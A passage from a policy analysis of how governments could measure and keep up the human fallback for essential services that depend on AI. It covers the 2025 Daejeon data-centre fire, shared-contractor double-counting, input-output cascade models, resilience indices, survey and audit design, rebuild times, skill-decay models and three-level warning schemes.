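On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. Officials first reported that 647 government computer systems had gone down, then raised the count to 709. This was a failure of computing in general rather than of AI specifically, but it is one of the few recent cases in which a whole country had to fall back on manual service in many places at once.

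While its websites were down, the South Korean government sent people to service counters. People who normally showed a digital identity card on their phones needed the physical card, and those who normally downloaded official certificates had to request them in person. Bereaved families who would have booked a cremation on a national website had to contact crematoria directly. These alternatives were slower, but they worked because the counters still existed and the clerks knew the procedures. If South Korea had closed the counters when its websites became popular, it could not have sent people there during the outage.

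Restoration took far longer than in any of the AI outages. More than a week after the fire, around four in five systems were still down. Engineers had most of them running by mid-November, and the government expected to finish moving the last ones to another data centre and restoring them by the end of December. The fire also destroyed an online drive where many civil servants kept their working files. About 858 terabytes of data were permanently lost because the drive had no outside backup.

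Throughout this period the government's main published figure was the share of systems it had restored, which doesn't measure how much service staff provided manually. To measure that, it could have divided the number of certificates, bookings and payments that staff completed each day by the number on a normal day. The long autumn holiday began a week after the fire, and the offices would have been quiet then anyway, so the same holiday a year earlier, or a service that the fire didn't affect, would have been a fairer comparison than the week before.

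Korean officials lost records but kept their knowledge, so the case is most useful for studying the logistics of a fallback, such as how quickly a government can tell the public where to go and whether service counters have enough staff.

### Long, simultaneous and total losses

None of these cases involved a loss of AI that was long, affected everyone and left no other AI to use. The Italian ban lasted about four weeks and blocked one product. The investors lost ChatGPT for hours. The Pentagon's staff moved from one model to others. The IT services firm permanently lost one program, but it was a single company and could presumably hire an accountant who still knew the work.

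In the first days of an outage, people wait, postpone tasks and work late. If the loss lasts longer, they may also recover old skills, hire help and drop tasks that turn out to be unnecessary, so output could rise or fall.

A loss of AI that hit everyone would be harder to measure, because difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that kept its AI. Researchers could instead compare heavy users with light ones. Suppose output falls by 40% in services where AI did 80% of the work, and by 10% where it did 20%. Each additional percentage point of AI use then goes with half a point of lost output, which implies that a service using no AI would lose nothing. But that service might lose a good deal of output too, because its telephones could be busy with customers whom the heavy users had turned away, and the heavy users might have hired its staff. The comparison would miss that loss and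 so understate the damage.

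## From single organisations to a national picture

Averaging the coverage ratios of a country's essential services would probably overstate how well the country could manage without AI, even if every service had held exercises to back up its ratio. Each organisation calculates its ratio as if it alone had lost its AI. It assumes that the telephones work, that suppliers deliver and that the extra staff in its plan are free to come.

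### When two plans count on the same people

Suppose a country's tax offices would together need 300 people to meet their minimum without AI, and so would its benefits offices. Each group has 150 people of its own and an agreement with an agency for 150 contractors, so each reports full cover. But if the agency has promised the same 150 contractors to both, there are only 450 people for 600 posts, or 75% of the people needed.

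Both reports are accurate. If only the tax offices lose their AI, all the contractors can go there. The shortage arises when both services lose their AI at once, perhaps because they depend on the same supplier or because the government has withdrawn a model everywhere. Somebody then has to choose between running both services at 75% of their minimum and running one at 100% and the other at 50%. Some of the contractors may also work weekdays in a hospital's billing department, and calling them up would leave a gap there that neither plan mentions.

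GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that hospitals and nursing homes had contracts with transport companies for evacuating patients in a hurricane. When several facilities in one community had to evacuate, they competed for the same vehicles and there weren't enough. According to GAO, federal agencies later worked with state and local health departments to compare needs with resources across hurricane-prone regions, and then hired extra ambulances for the Gulf and East Coast states. The agencies couldn't tell how many to hire until the whole region's needs had been added up.

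The same problem can develop gradually as people change employers. Menon Economics (2026), in a report for a Norwegian engineers' union, notes that municipalities are losing engineers who understand water and sewage while consulting firms are gaining them. The country may have as many such engineers as before, but if ten municipalities all plan to call the same consultancy in an emergency, they are together relying on far more engineers than there are.

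Sweden's war planning has a remedy for this. According to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, the national conscription agency (Plikt- och prövningsverket) keeps a register of everyone with a wartime post so that nobody has more than one. At the end of 2025 the register covered 780,622 people, and 1,238 organisations had registered staff in it. Livsmedelsföretagen (2023), the food industry's trade association, describes how the check works. A company identifies the posts it must fill to keep operating, and the agency compares the company's staff list with the register. If the armed forces have already claimed someone on the list, they can decide to release that person.

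The same check would find the 150 shared contractors at once, provided both groups of offices supplied names, but it wouldn't settle who gets them. Swedish organisations currently resolve such conflicts by talking to the armed forces, on the principle that people should serve where they are most useful. Because more employers are now claiming people, the Swedish government has told three agencies to propose a clearer procedure by January 11, 2027 (Regeringen, *Uppdrag om att föreslå en modell för att hantera konkurrens om personal*, 2026). A register also depends on employers continuing to use it. The number of private companies with registered staff rose from 38 in 2023 to 150 in 2025, but Plikt- och prövningsverket complains that several organisations have removed their staff or put off registering them while the government considers new rules.

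For AI fallbacks, the register would also need to record when each person last did the work unaided.

### How a loss spreads between services

Services also depend on one another's output. In 2018, a US advisory council warned that a major failure of the electricity grid could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and health care (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*).

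Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this kind of spread, which they call propagation, from common-mode failure, in which one weakness causes several services to fail under similar conditions. They point out that simultaneous failures don't by themselves prove a cascade. If the electricity and telephone companies both falter at the same time, they may have bought the same AI model. Using different models would help prevent such common-mode failures, but it wouldn't keep a telephone mast working without power.

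The *inoperability input-output model* estimates how far a loss will spread. It adapts the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who described an economy as a table of what each industry buys from the others. Haimes and Jiang proposed the original version in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, and Haimes, Santos and colleagues gave the main statement of the theory in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (2005). Its equation is:

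q = A\*q + c\*

- *q* is a list with one number for each sector, its *inoperability*. This is the share of normal output that the sector ends up losing, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (no output).
- *c\** is a list of the direct losses, which the outside shock causes before the sectors affect each other.
- *A\** is a table of how strongly the sectors depend on each other. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the inoperability that sector *i* suffers for each unit of inoperability in sector *j*.
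- *A\*q* is therefore the loss that each sector suffers because other sectors aren't working fully.

Suppose a loss of AI directly costs the electricity sector 10% of its output and the telephone sector 30%. Electricity crews need telephones to coordinate repairs, so electricity loses another 0.2 points for every point that telephones lose. Telephones need power, and lose 0.5 points for every point that electricity loses. With electricity as sector 1 and telephones as sector 2:

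q₁ = 0.1 + 0.2q₂

q₂ = 0.3 + 0.5q₁

Putting the equation for q₂ into the one for q₁ gives q₁ = 0.16 + 0.1q₁, so q₁ = 0.16 ÷ 0.9, or about 17.8%. Then q₂ = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.178, or about 38.9%. The losses can also be worked out in rounds:

| | Electricity loses | Telephones lose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 10% | 30% |
| After one round of effects | 16% | 35% |
| After two rounds | 17% | 38% |
| After three rounds | 17.6% | 38.5% |
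| Final level | 17.8% | 38.9% |

With many sectors, a computer solves all the equations at once as q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*, where *I* is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rounds settle only if the effects shrink as they pass between sectors. Here, a loss that passes from electricity to telephones and back is reduced to a tenth of its size (0.5 × 0.2).

Disruption that spreads between sectors can change whether a service meets its minimum. If the telephone sector's minimum is 65% of normal output, an exercise limited to that sector would show output of 70% and a coverage ratio of 1.08. Including the effects of disruption in the electricity sector would lower output to 61.1% and the ratio to 0.94.

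A later version of the model adds time:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

In each period *t*, a sector's loss moves part of the way towards the loss that the basic equation would give. *K* holds each sector's speed. Orsi and Santos (2009) used this version in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia* to study the effects of workers falling ill. In their model, a four-week pandemic that infected 15% of people would cost the state an expected $4.6 billion, or 1.3% of its GDP, and the slowest sectors would take 63 days after it ended to recover almost completely.

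Orsi and Santos's method comes close to what a study of AI withdrawal would need. They first converted missing workers into lost output, using each sector's reliance on labour, which ranged from 81% in a category that included federal employees to 4% in real estate. Such a study would need the equivalent figure for each sector's reliance on AI, which AI-off exercises could supply. Orsi and Santos concede that their results are hard to verify because historical data is scarce, although the results were close to an official estimate. *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* later applied the same version of the model to labour lost in a real pandemic.

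### Objections to the model

The model assumes that dependence is fixed and proportional. Each point of lost electricity reduces telephone service by half a point, however large the loss is and however long it lasts. But telephone masts may have batteries, which would keep the service running for some hours before it dropped sharply. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, by Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, extends the model to infrastructure with several levels of failure and applies it to a power grid and a water network. This version should suit AI, since many services would slow down without it but few would stop completely.

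A more serious objection concerns the numbers in A\*, which researchers usually calculate from national accounts because governments publish those. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), a study of power cuts, gives the formula A\* = x̂⁻¹Ax̂, where *A* holds what each sector buys from the others per unit of its own output, and *x̂* holds each sector's total output. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of A\* is the share of sector *i*'s output that sector *j* normally buys. If the entry for electricity and telephones is 0.2, telephone companies buy 20% of the electricity. If they cut their purchases by a tenth, the electricity sector loses 2% of its sales.

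That is the loss of a customer, but a society that has lost its AI has to worry much more about the loss of a supplier, and the amount spent on a supplier is a poor guide to the effect of losing it. A hospital may spend less than 1% of its budget on telephones and still be unable to send out an ambulance without them. In this standard form, *c\** is also a fall in what final customers buy, so an analyst must first convert lost capacity into lost demand, and there is no obviously correct way to do it.

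Mistakes in that conversion can count the same loss twice. In an economy where each unit of lost demand reduces total output by two units, entering a 50% direct loss for every sector would give a total loss of 100%, even though half the capacity remains. The model also leaves out most of the ways people adapt, such as buying from a competitor that still works. It may therefore rank sectors wrongly when a government is deciding which to help first.

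*Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) describes the model as a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of ordinary input-output analysis. The model's results therefore deserve about as much trust as those of any other calculation that assumes the economy's buying patterns stay fixed during a disaster.

The equations are still useful if planners estimate the dependences by asking operators and studying real outages. Planners can then find out which estimates matter. In the example, the telephone sector stays above its 65% minimum as long as its dependence on electricity is below about 0.29. Planners therefore only need to know whether the dependence is above 0.29, not its exact value, and they might learn this by testing the masts' batteries. They also have to remove double-counted staff beforehand, because the direct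 losses of 10% and 30% are too low if both sectors rely on the same contractors.

### Rose's share of the loss avoided

Adding up different services needs a common unit, since nobody can add insurance claims to kilowatt-hours. Economists who study disasters use money. Rose (2018), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters*, measures resilience by how much of the possible loss people avoid:

resilience = loss avoided ÷ largest potential loss

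The best-known example is the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. REMI's *Modeling Economic Resilience to Disasters* (2019) reports that if all 1,100 firms in the area had gone out of business, the interruption would have cost $43 billion of GDP. But 95% survived by relocating, most of them within two to four months. The actual loss was $12 billion, so the firms avoided 72% of the potential loss.

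Rose distinguishes *static* resilience, the ability to keep functioning with the resources that remain, from *dynamic* resilience, the ability to recover quickly through repair and investment. Coverage ratios roughly measure the first, and rebuild times the second. In the insurance office's exercise, the staff could have decided 1,003 of 4,800 urgent claims without AI. If the largest potential loss is all 4,800 going undecided, they could have avoided 21% of it, which is also the office's coverage ratio.

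A country would need to adapt Rose's formula before using it to measure how well it could operate without AI. The formula includes losses avoided by any successful response, even switching to another AI provider, so the analyst should count only losses avoided through human work and non-AI tools.

The country should also publish the loss that people could not avoid. Suppose that losing AI today could cost €10 billion a month and that people could avoid 70% of this, leaving a loss of €3 billion. Ten years later, AI does far more of the work and the potential loss is €50 billion a month. If people could still avoid 70%, the score would be the same, but the remaining loss would be €15 billion.

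Weighting services by their monetary value introduces its own bias, since an hour of a bank's trading may be worth more than a month of home visits to the elderly. *Economic Resilience* (2016) argues that the harm a disaster does to people's welfare depends on how the losses are distributed as well as on their total.

### An average, a weakest link or a dashboard

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience to help manage the risks of advanced AI. Anyone who does this has to decide how to present many results together. Consider five invented services, each without AI for a month, with shared staff counted once and effects between services included:

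| | Coverage ratio this year | Coverage ratio next year |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Electricity | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Water | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hospitals | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Benefits | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| **Weakest link** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Services below their minimum** | 1 | 2 |

The average rises in the year when hospitals drop below their minimum, because payments have gained more than hospitals have lost. Spare payment clerks can't treat patients, so the higher average doesn't help anyone in hospital. Capping every ratio at 1 would stop a surplus in one service from offsetting a shortage in another, but the average would then fall only from 0.86 to 0.84, which few people would notice.

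Weighting the components doesn't solve this, because a weighted average still lets one service make up for another. Rose observes that practically every resilience index gives its components equal weight, and suggests weighting them by how much loss each response prevents, which is better. Rose also criticises indices for relying heavily on background conditions such as literacy and unemployment, which nobody can change quickly. An AI index could make the same mistake by including, for instance, the number of university graduates, who may never have done the work in question.

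A weakest-link score takes the lowest ratio as the country's result. It shows that benefits are in serious trouble, and a government can't improve it by spending on services that are already safe. But it doesn't change when hospitals get worse, and one faulty measurement can determine the result. It works best for steps that happen in sequence. If an office can screen 5,000 payments a day but release only 2,000, it can deliver only 2,000.

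The national picture is better reported as a *dashboard* that shows each service separately, because a service below its minimum does unacceptable harm however good the results are elsewhere. Each row should show the coverage ratio for a stated duration, the rebuild time and whether the evidence comes from staff records, an exercise or a real loss of AI. If the public needs a single figure, the number of services below their minimum is the most defensible, though it counts a narrow failure the same as a complete one. The government should fix the list of services in advance, because officials will otherwise be tempted to drop a service with embarrassing results.

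Averaging is reasonable within a service when organisations can take over each other's work. If ten benefits offices can exchange cases, the analyst can divide their total output without AI by their total minimum output.

### Who could collect the figures

Financial supervisors have the best starting point because UK banks and insurers already prepare service maps and self-assessments. A supervisor could add a question about how much of each service people could deliver without AI. But its powers cover only the firms it regulates, and hospitals may be planning to rely on the same contractors as those firms.

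Regulators of power plants and grids have inspectors who know what a drill should look like, and the NRC's drill figures show that regulators can collect results every quarter. But much of a country's infrastructure is less closely supervised than nuclear power. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

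A statistical office can reach organisations in every sector and knows how to draw a sample. Such offices generally promise to keep individual answers confidential and use them only for statistics. This encourages honest answers, but it may also prevent an office from telling a hospital's regulator that the hospital could not operate safely without its AI systems.

Civil-preparedness agencies, which plan for disasters and war, cover many services at once. The best model is probably Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB), which has surveyed municipalities about their preparedness since 2002. In 2025, it sent the questionnaire to the preparedness coordinator in every municipality, regional governors' offices sent reminders, and 92% responded (DSB, 2025). The questions closely follow the wording of the law on municipalities' duties, so DSB can track compliance from year to year.

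Among those that replied, 99% had carried out the required analysis of local risks, but only 68% had one that met all eight minimum requirements. The share with an analysis had been at least 97% in every year since 2019, so anyone who followed only that figure would have missed the shortfall in quality.

Plans were also more common than practice. In the same survey, 79% had a plan for distributing emergency drinking water, but only 37% had rehearsed a loss of tap water with their crisis managers in the previous three years. For a long failure of power and communications, 62% had planned other ways to reach residents, such as fixed information points. DSB pointed out that the 2025 survey couldn't show whether anyone had practised these plans, and its *Kommuneundersøkelsen 2026* (2026) added a question about this.

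A survey of AI fallbacks could begin in the same way, with a few questions tied to legal duties and, from the first year, a question about exercises. But the law would first have to create such duties. The survey would also have to collect numbers, because a great many organisations would answer yes to "Have you planned for the loss of your AI?" DSB's method relies on what coordinators know, and an organisation's map of its AI is often incomplete, as *The AI Resilience Gap* found with firms.

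In the most workable arrangement, sector regulators would use their existing powers to collect results, and a civil-preparedness agency would compare the staff lists, since no single regulator can see that a bank and a hospital have named the same people.

Sampling can keep the cost down. If ten large hospitals treat 60% of a country's patients, the agency should survey all ten and a random selection of the small ones, and weight the results by patients instead of by hospitals. It also has to account for organisations that don't respond. If none of the 8% of Norwegian municipalities that didn't respond had a complete risk analysis, the true national figure would be about 63%, and if all of them did, it would be about 71%. That range is tolerable, but with a response rate of 50% it would run from 34% to 84%.

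### What to publish

A table showing which hospitals can't function without a particular supplier's model would be useful to both patients and extortionists. Municipal preparedness is less sensitive, and DSB has been fairly open about it. It published the raw data from *Kommuneundersøkelsen 2023*, and its 2026 report names the municipalities that hadn't completed the survey.

For AI fallbacks, the agency could publish a nationwide ratio for each service and keep the names of organisations, suppliers and fallback staff secret. Even combined figures can reveal too much when few organisations contribute to them. If a region's two equal-sized hospitals have an average ratio of 0.8, a hospital that knows its own ratio is 1.1 can work out that the other's is 0.5. The agency would have to merge such regions with others, or report only whether the service meets its minimum.

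Secrecy also protects managers who have let their fallback decay and the ministers who allowed it. A parliamentary committee with access to the full results could check whether the published summary is fair. The agency could also publish an organisation's poor result after the organisation has fixed the problem, when the information is less useful to an attacker.

### Honest reporting when scores matter

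When the figures have no consequences, organisations have little reason to distort them or to fill in the form carefully. Once a low ratio can lead to an order to hire staff, they have a reason to report a high one. Besides staging a flattering exercise, they can lower the minimum, count people who haven't practised for years or report the ratio for three days instead of a month. The regulator should therefore set the minimum, the duration and the rule on recent practice, then collect the raw numbers and calculate the ratio itself.

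Random audits can catch much of the rest. Suppose 200 hospitals report an average ratio of 1.10. Inspectors choose 20 at random, pick the staff themselves and measure how much they can do without AI. If those 20 hospitals also reported an average of 1.10 but the inspectors find 0.88, the reports are about a quarter too high. Multiplying the national average by 0.8 gives a better estimate, but a rough one because it rests on only 20 audits. It also doesn't show which of the other 180 hospitals exaggerated.

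A hospital with a one in ten chance of an audit each year may risk misreporting its ratio. The regulator can add visits where the figures look odd, for example when a ratio jumps although the hospital has hired nobody. The pattern across all hospitals may also reveal misreporting. If 30 hospitals report ratios between 1.00 and 1.05 and only four report ratios between 0.95 and 1.00, some of the 30 have probably rounded up.

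Penalties should be heavier for a false report than for a low score. A hospital that reports a ratio of 0.6 could get time and perhaps money to improve, while one that reports 1.1 and is found to have 0.6 should be fined. The auditors should also be independent of the ministry that runs the hospitals, because a ministry that has promised parliament a better national figure has the same reason to exaggerate as the hospitals.

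## Setting warning levels while a return is still possible

Suppose a water company has 60 operators who could run its treatment works without AI, and needs 40 of them to meet its minimum. Its coverage ratio is 1.5. When the company introduces AI, it closes its three-year training scheme for new operators. Three operators then leave each year and nobody replaces them. The ratio stays above 1 for six years and falls to 0.98 in the seventh. The company can't correct this quickly, because anyone it hires that year will need three years to qualify, and by then another nine operators will have left.

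The coverage ratio is a late signal because it counts people who learned the work years ago. In this case it was still 1.5 when the company made the decision that caused the shortage. The company could set its warning level at the number of operators it needs plus the number it expects to lose while it trains replacements, which is 40 + 9 = 49 operators, or a ratio of about 1.23. The company would reach this level in the fourth year, in time to act if it still had people who could teach.

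### How long the claims office would need

For an organisation already below its minimum, rebuild time matters more than the exact ratio. In the insurance claims office's exercise, staff took 28 minutes per claim, and at that speed the office needs 345 people at their desks. Since 80% of staff are present on an average day, it needs 432 qualified employees, and it has 90. If it can train 40 people every half-year, it would have 410 after eight intakes and 450 after nine, so its rebuild time is four and a half years.

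This assumes that enough people apply, that they all pass and that nobody leaves, including the trainers. If each trainer can look after three recruits, an intake of 40 needs 14 experienced employees to train it. If seven of them retire, the intake shrinks to 21. Departures among the other staff matter just as much. The office was losing 12 of its 90 practised employees a year, or one in 15 every six months.

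| Situation | Recruits every half-year | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 40 | 4.5 years |
| Seven of the 14 trainers retire | 21 | 8.5 years |
| One in 15 qualified staff leaves every half-year | 40 | 8.5 years |
| Both | 21 | Never |

In the last case, the number of qualified staff levels off at 315, because at that size 21 people leave and 21 arrive every half-year. The office could grow beyond that by letting new staff train others after a few years, though they would have less experience to pass on. If all 14 trainers retired before the rebuilding began, the office would have to find its first teachers somewhere else.

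The coverage ratio would also fall from 0.21 to 0.17 while the 14 trainers are teaching, so a regulator who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the office had got worse.

### When a return is feasible

A planned return to human work is feasible while the rebuild time is shorter than the time available. That is the period for which the organisation can safely keep the AI running, plus any period for which the public can endure the loss of the service:

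rebuild time < safe running time + endurable loss

Suppose a new law gives insurers five years to stop using AI for claims. The claims office could comply with six months to spare if nobody leaves. If its supplier instead announces that it will withdraw the product in two years, the office can't train enough people in time and will have to find another supplier. If engineers discover a flaw so dangerous that the AI must stop today, all that matters is how long people can endure the loss, and a claimant waiting for rent money can endure it for a few days at most.

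Switching suppliers can extend the safe running time only when the problem is with one supplier. Notice periods can also be short. The Pentagon had six months to remove Claude, and it was only changing suppliers. Since nobody knows in advance why a service might have to give up its AI, the office could report the shortest notice it could meet, which is currently four and a half years.

### A model in which skill collapses suddenly

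The water company loses its operators at a steady rate, so anyone who watched the right numbers would see the shortage coming. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that human skill may instead hold up for a long time and then collapse once AI becomes good enough. Their model, from March 2026, follows two quantities. *H* is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. One equation gives the speed at which each of them changes:

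dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

- *α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D)* is learning, and α is its rate. People learn faster when they already know something (*H*), more slowly as they approach mastery (*1 − H*), and only from tasks they still do themselves (*1 − D*). The small number ε, set at 0.01, stands for the ability to relearn from almost nothing through education or training.
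- *βHD* is forgetting, and β is its rate. People can forget only what they know, and they forget faster the more they delegate.
- *γ(K − H)(1 − D)D* is the attraction of better AI. *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*, and γ is how strongly people respond to the gap. The factor *(1 − D)D* makes delegation start slowly, speed up and level off near 100%.
- *δD(1 − D)D̄* is social pressure. *D̄* is the average delegation in the population, and δ is how strongly people follow it.

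With the model's standard settings (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), people with a capability of 0.8 keep improving if they delegate 10% of their tasks, stay about the same if they delegate a quarter, and get worse if they delegate half. Social pressure can increase delegation even when the AI is less capable than the people using it. With γ and δ both at 0.5, people with a capability of 0.8 will delegate more and more work to an AI with a capability of 0.7 once average delegation passes 10%.

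Such a population ends up either fully capable and delegating nothing, or fully dependent with no capability left. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with 50 repetitions for each level of AI capability, *K*. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold near 0.85, where they found the steepest fall. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

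The simulation also tested required practice without AI as a remedy. At *K* = 0.9, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI ended with a capability of 0.305, compared with 0.159 for people with no such requirement. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.305 is well below 0.5, their own threshold for resilience. Of the practice levels they tried, only 40% produced a final capability above that threshold, at 0.53.

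One paper's most alarming prediction is that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

### Testing the model

Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting separately for school lessons, endoscopy, navigation and flying, using one measured decline for each. A formula with one adjustable rate can always match one number, so these matches are not evidence that the curve has the right shape. They acknowledge this, but see value in the same equations working on such different timescales.

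The declines themselves are also doubtful. For flying, they use a result that 38% of airline pilots failed certain tasks. This matches a figure from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), in which 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems turned off. Six of them flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing. A pilot can miss a heading after losing very little skill, so a 38% failure rate doesn't mean that pilots had lost 38% of their skill. The pilots also hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much they had declined.

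The estimated forgetting rate also depends on the task chosen. In the same simulator sessions, one pilot in 16 failed to tune in a radio beacon, and seven in 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Over the 240 months the model assumes, those results would give forgetting rates that differ about ninefold.

For navigation, the model relies on *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), which tested 50 drivers in virtual mazes and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS for more hours in between tended to do worse on one part of the test, with a correlation of −0.68. Park and colleagues treat this as consistent with a 30% loss of ability. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not how much ability anyone lost, and with 13 people the true correlation could plausibly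 be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10.

The endoscopy figure comes from the Polish colonoscopy study and has the same uncertainties. The school figure compares students who had used GPT-4 with classmates who hadn't, so it may reflect skills the students never learned rather than skills they forgot.

Park and colleagues also fitted their capability equation to maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, taken from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They used the spread of the internet in each country as a stand-in for delegation, and the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Much of this fit could come from lasting differences between countries, since some score far above others in every round. The fit also doesn't show that internet use caused the declines in scores, as Park and colleagues concede.

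Newer results make a single cause less likely. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average maths score in its member countries fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, and reading fell by about 14, but science didn't change. If the internet were eroding students' abilities in general, science scores should presumably have fallen too. The record drop in maths, 15 points, came between 2018 and 2022, which included the pandemic (OECD, *International launch of PISA 2025*, 2026). Maths did fall by more in member countries over the decade to 2025 (22 points) than in the others (8 points), many of which went online later, and this fits the model (OECD, 2026). But those countries also differ in many other ways.

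The threshold near 0.85 appears only in the simulation. In the equations, full capability is stable until *K* reaches 1, when the AI matches a fully competent person. Below that, as AI improves, the amount a population can delegate without becoming dependent shrinks gradually, with no sudden change at 0.85. With the standard settings, the balance point between independence and dependence is 12% of tasks when *K* is 0.80, 9% at 0.85, 6% at 0.90 and 3% at 0.95.

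Park and colleagues explain that random variation in the simulation pushes people past the balance point early. The simulation's starting point probably matters too. Its people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and 10% of their tasks delegated, and at *K* = 0.85 they would become dependent under the equations alone. The threshold also varies with the AI's "scope", a setting that appears in neither equation.

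More fundamentally, the paper's own equation does not support its claim of near-irreversible loss. The paper says that people with no capability left would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of it. Solving the equation with the same settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability returns, and another passage in the paper gives 78. Under full delegation, capability takes about 100 units to fall from 1 to 0.05, so recovery in the model takes roughly as long as the loss, and a decade of delegation would require roughly a decade of practice.

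That holds only while ε is above zero. If nobody can teach and no manuals remain, ε is zero, and people who have lost all their skill never regain it. This is probably the most useful lesson from the model, and it applies to the claims office once all its trainers have retired.

Park and colleagues call the threshold of 0.85 an untested hypothesis. Even if it were right, it would make a poor warning level. They estimate *K* by dividing an AI's scores by those of human experts on four tests, which cover general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, although it was below 0.85 in coding and law. By May 2024 a later model, GPT-4o, was above 0.85 on all four, so a government couldn't use the threshold to decide which service to look at first.

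### Signs that come earlier

The earliest sign of trouble is usually that newcomers stop learning to do the work unaided. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm with junior and senior staff, and finds that AI reduces demand for juniors first because it mostly takes over their tasks. In every version of the model where the number of juniors reaches a low point, that point comes in 2027. The model also matches the direction of the early-career employment gap in payroll data up to mid-2026. The paper assumes a speed of AI adoption, so the 2027 date is only as reliable as that assumption.

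Firms have an understandable reason to let this happen. Suppose an AI decides 100 claims a day and an employee decides 60. If the firm gives the employee a tenth of the work, it decides four fewer claims a day. Suppose this practice means that the employee can still decide 60 claims a day when the AI fails, instead of 40. The firm then gains 20 claims on each of those days, so it breaks even if the AI fails one day in five. If the AI fails one day in fifty, the firm recovers only about a tenth of the claims it lost. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that society will want to withdraw an AI that works well.

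*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) analyses this trade-off in a two-period model. It finds that more reliable AI can weaken the motive to keep people practised, but can also strengthen it, because people may learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. A firm that cares only about its fallback gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. When workers can easily change jobs, the firm may instead favour more skilled workers in order to attract them. An auditor who finds plenty of practice in a firm should therefore check who is getting it.

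A simple indicator is the number of people who qualify to work unaided each year divided by the number of qualified people who leave. When the claims office replaced its 12 leavers with recruits who had only ever worked with AI, this ratio was 0 in the first year, although headcount hadn't changed. By contrast, the coverage ratio took three years to fall from 0.29 to 0.18. The indicator can mislead if a service is shrinking on purpose, or if people learn the work by another route. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows that AI can prevent people from learning by doing, but in some circumstances may lead them to acquire more skill.

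The retirement of a non-AI system is easy to observe because it has a date. While the old rules engine still runs, an organisation can return to it within days. Once its licence has lapsed and the people who maintained it have left, the organisation has to buy or build another. This lengthens the rebuild time only if replacing the system takes longer than the other work, such as training staff. If a new system took two years, the claims office could install it during training, and its rebuild time would still be four and a half years. For a service that could train its staff in six months, the rebuild time would rise from six months to two years. An auditor should ask to see the old system start up, since an archived copy that nobody can run is another fictional fallback.

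A more speculative sign is that staff take longer to recover their speed with each exercise. Claims took 32 minutes on the first day of the office's exercise and 25 on the third. If the next year's team needed a week to reach 25 minutes and the following year's team needed two weeks, something would be wrong even though both teams reached that speed.

The theory behind this comes from the study of tipping points. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances as gradual change brings it close to a tipping point. *Measuring complexity* (2019) reports that researchers have measured this in cyanobacteria, microbes that live on light, as the light became stronger. But recovery would not be expected to slow before a collapse in which a random shock pushes a system out of a state that was as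 stable as ever. Park and colleagues recommend watching for slower recovery, yet they attribute their own threshold to random shocks. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) argues more generally that estimating how fast a system recovers and estimating how close it is to a tipping point are different problems, so no single statistic is best for both.

Yearly exercises are hard to use as a warning for AI fallbacks because each provides only one figure, from different employees and different claims than the year before. Training records would show a problem long before these figures revealed a clear trend. Slower recovery is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator shouldn't order anyone to hire staff because of it.

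### Three warning levels and their cost

A regulator could combine these signs with rebuild time in a three-level scheme. The cutoffs below are starting points, much as the NRC's were.

| Level | What triggers it | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | For a year, more people who can work unaided leave than qualify, or a non-AI system is about to close | Gives staff regular practice and keeps the old system running |
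| Restore | The coverage ratio falls to its warning level, or rebuild time exceeds half the time available | Reopens training and stops cutting fallback staff |
| Restrict | Rebuild time exceeds the time available | Gives the AI no further tasks in that service, and simplifies the service |

The "time available" depends on the notice the regulator wants each service to be able to meet. The claims office would be at Restore with five years and at Restrict with two.

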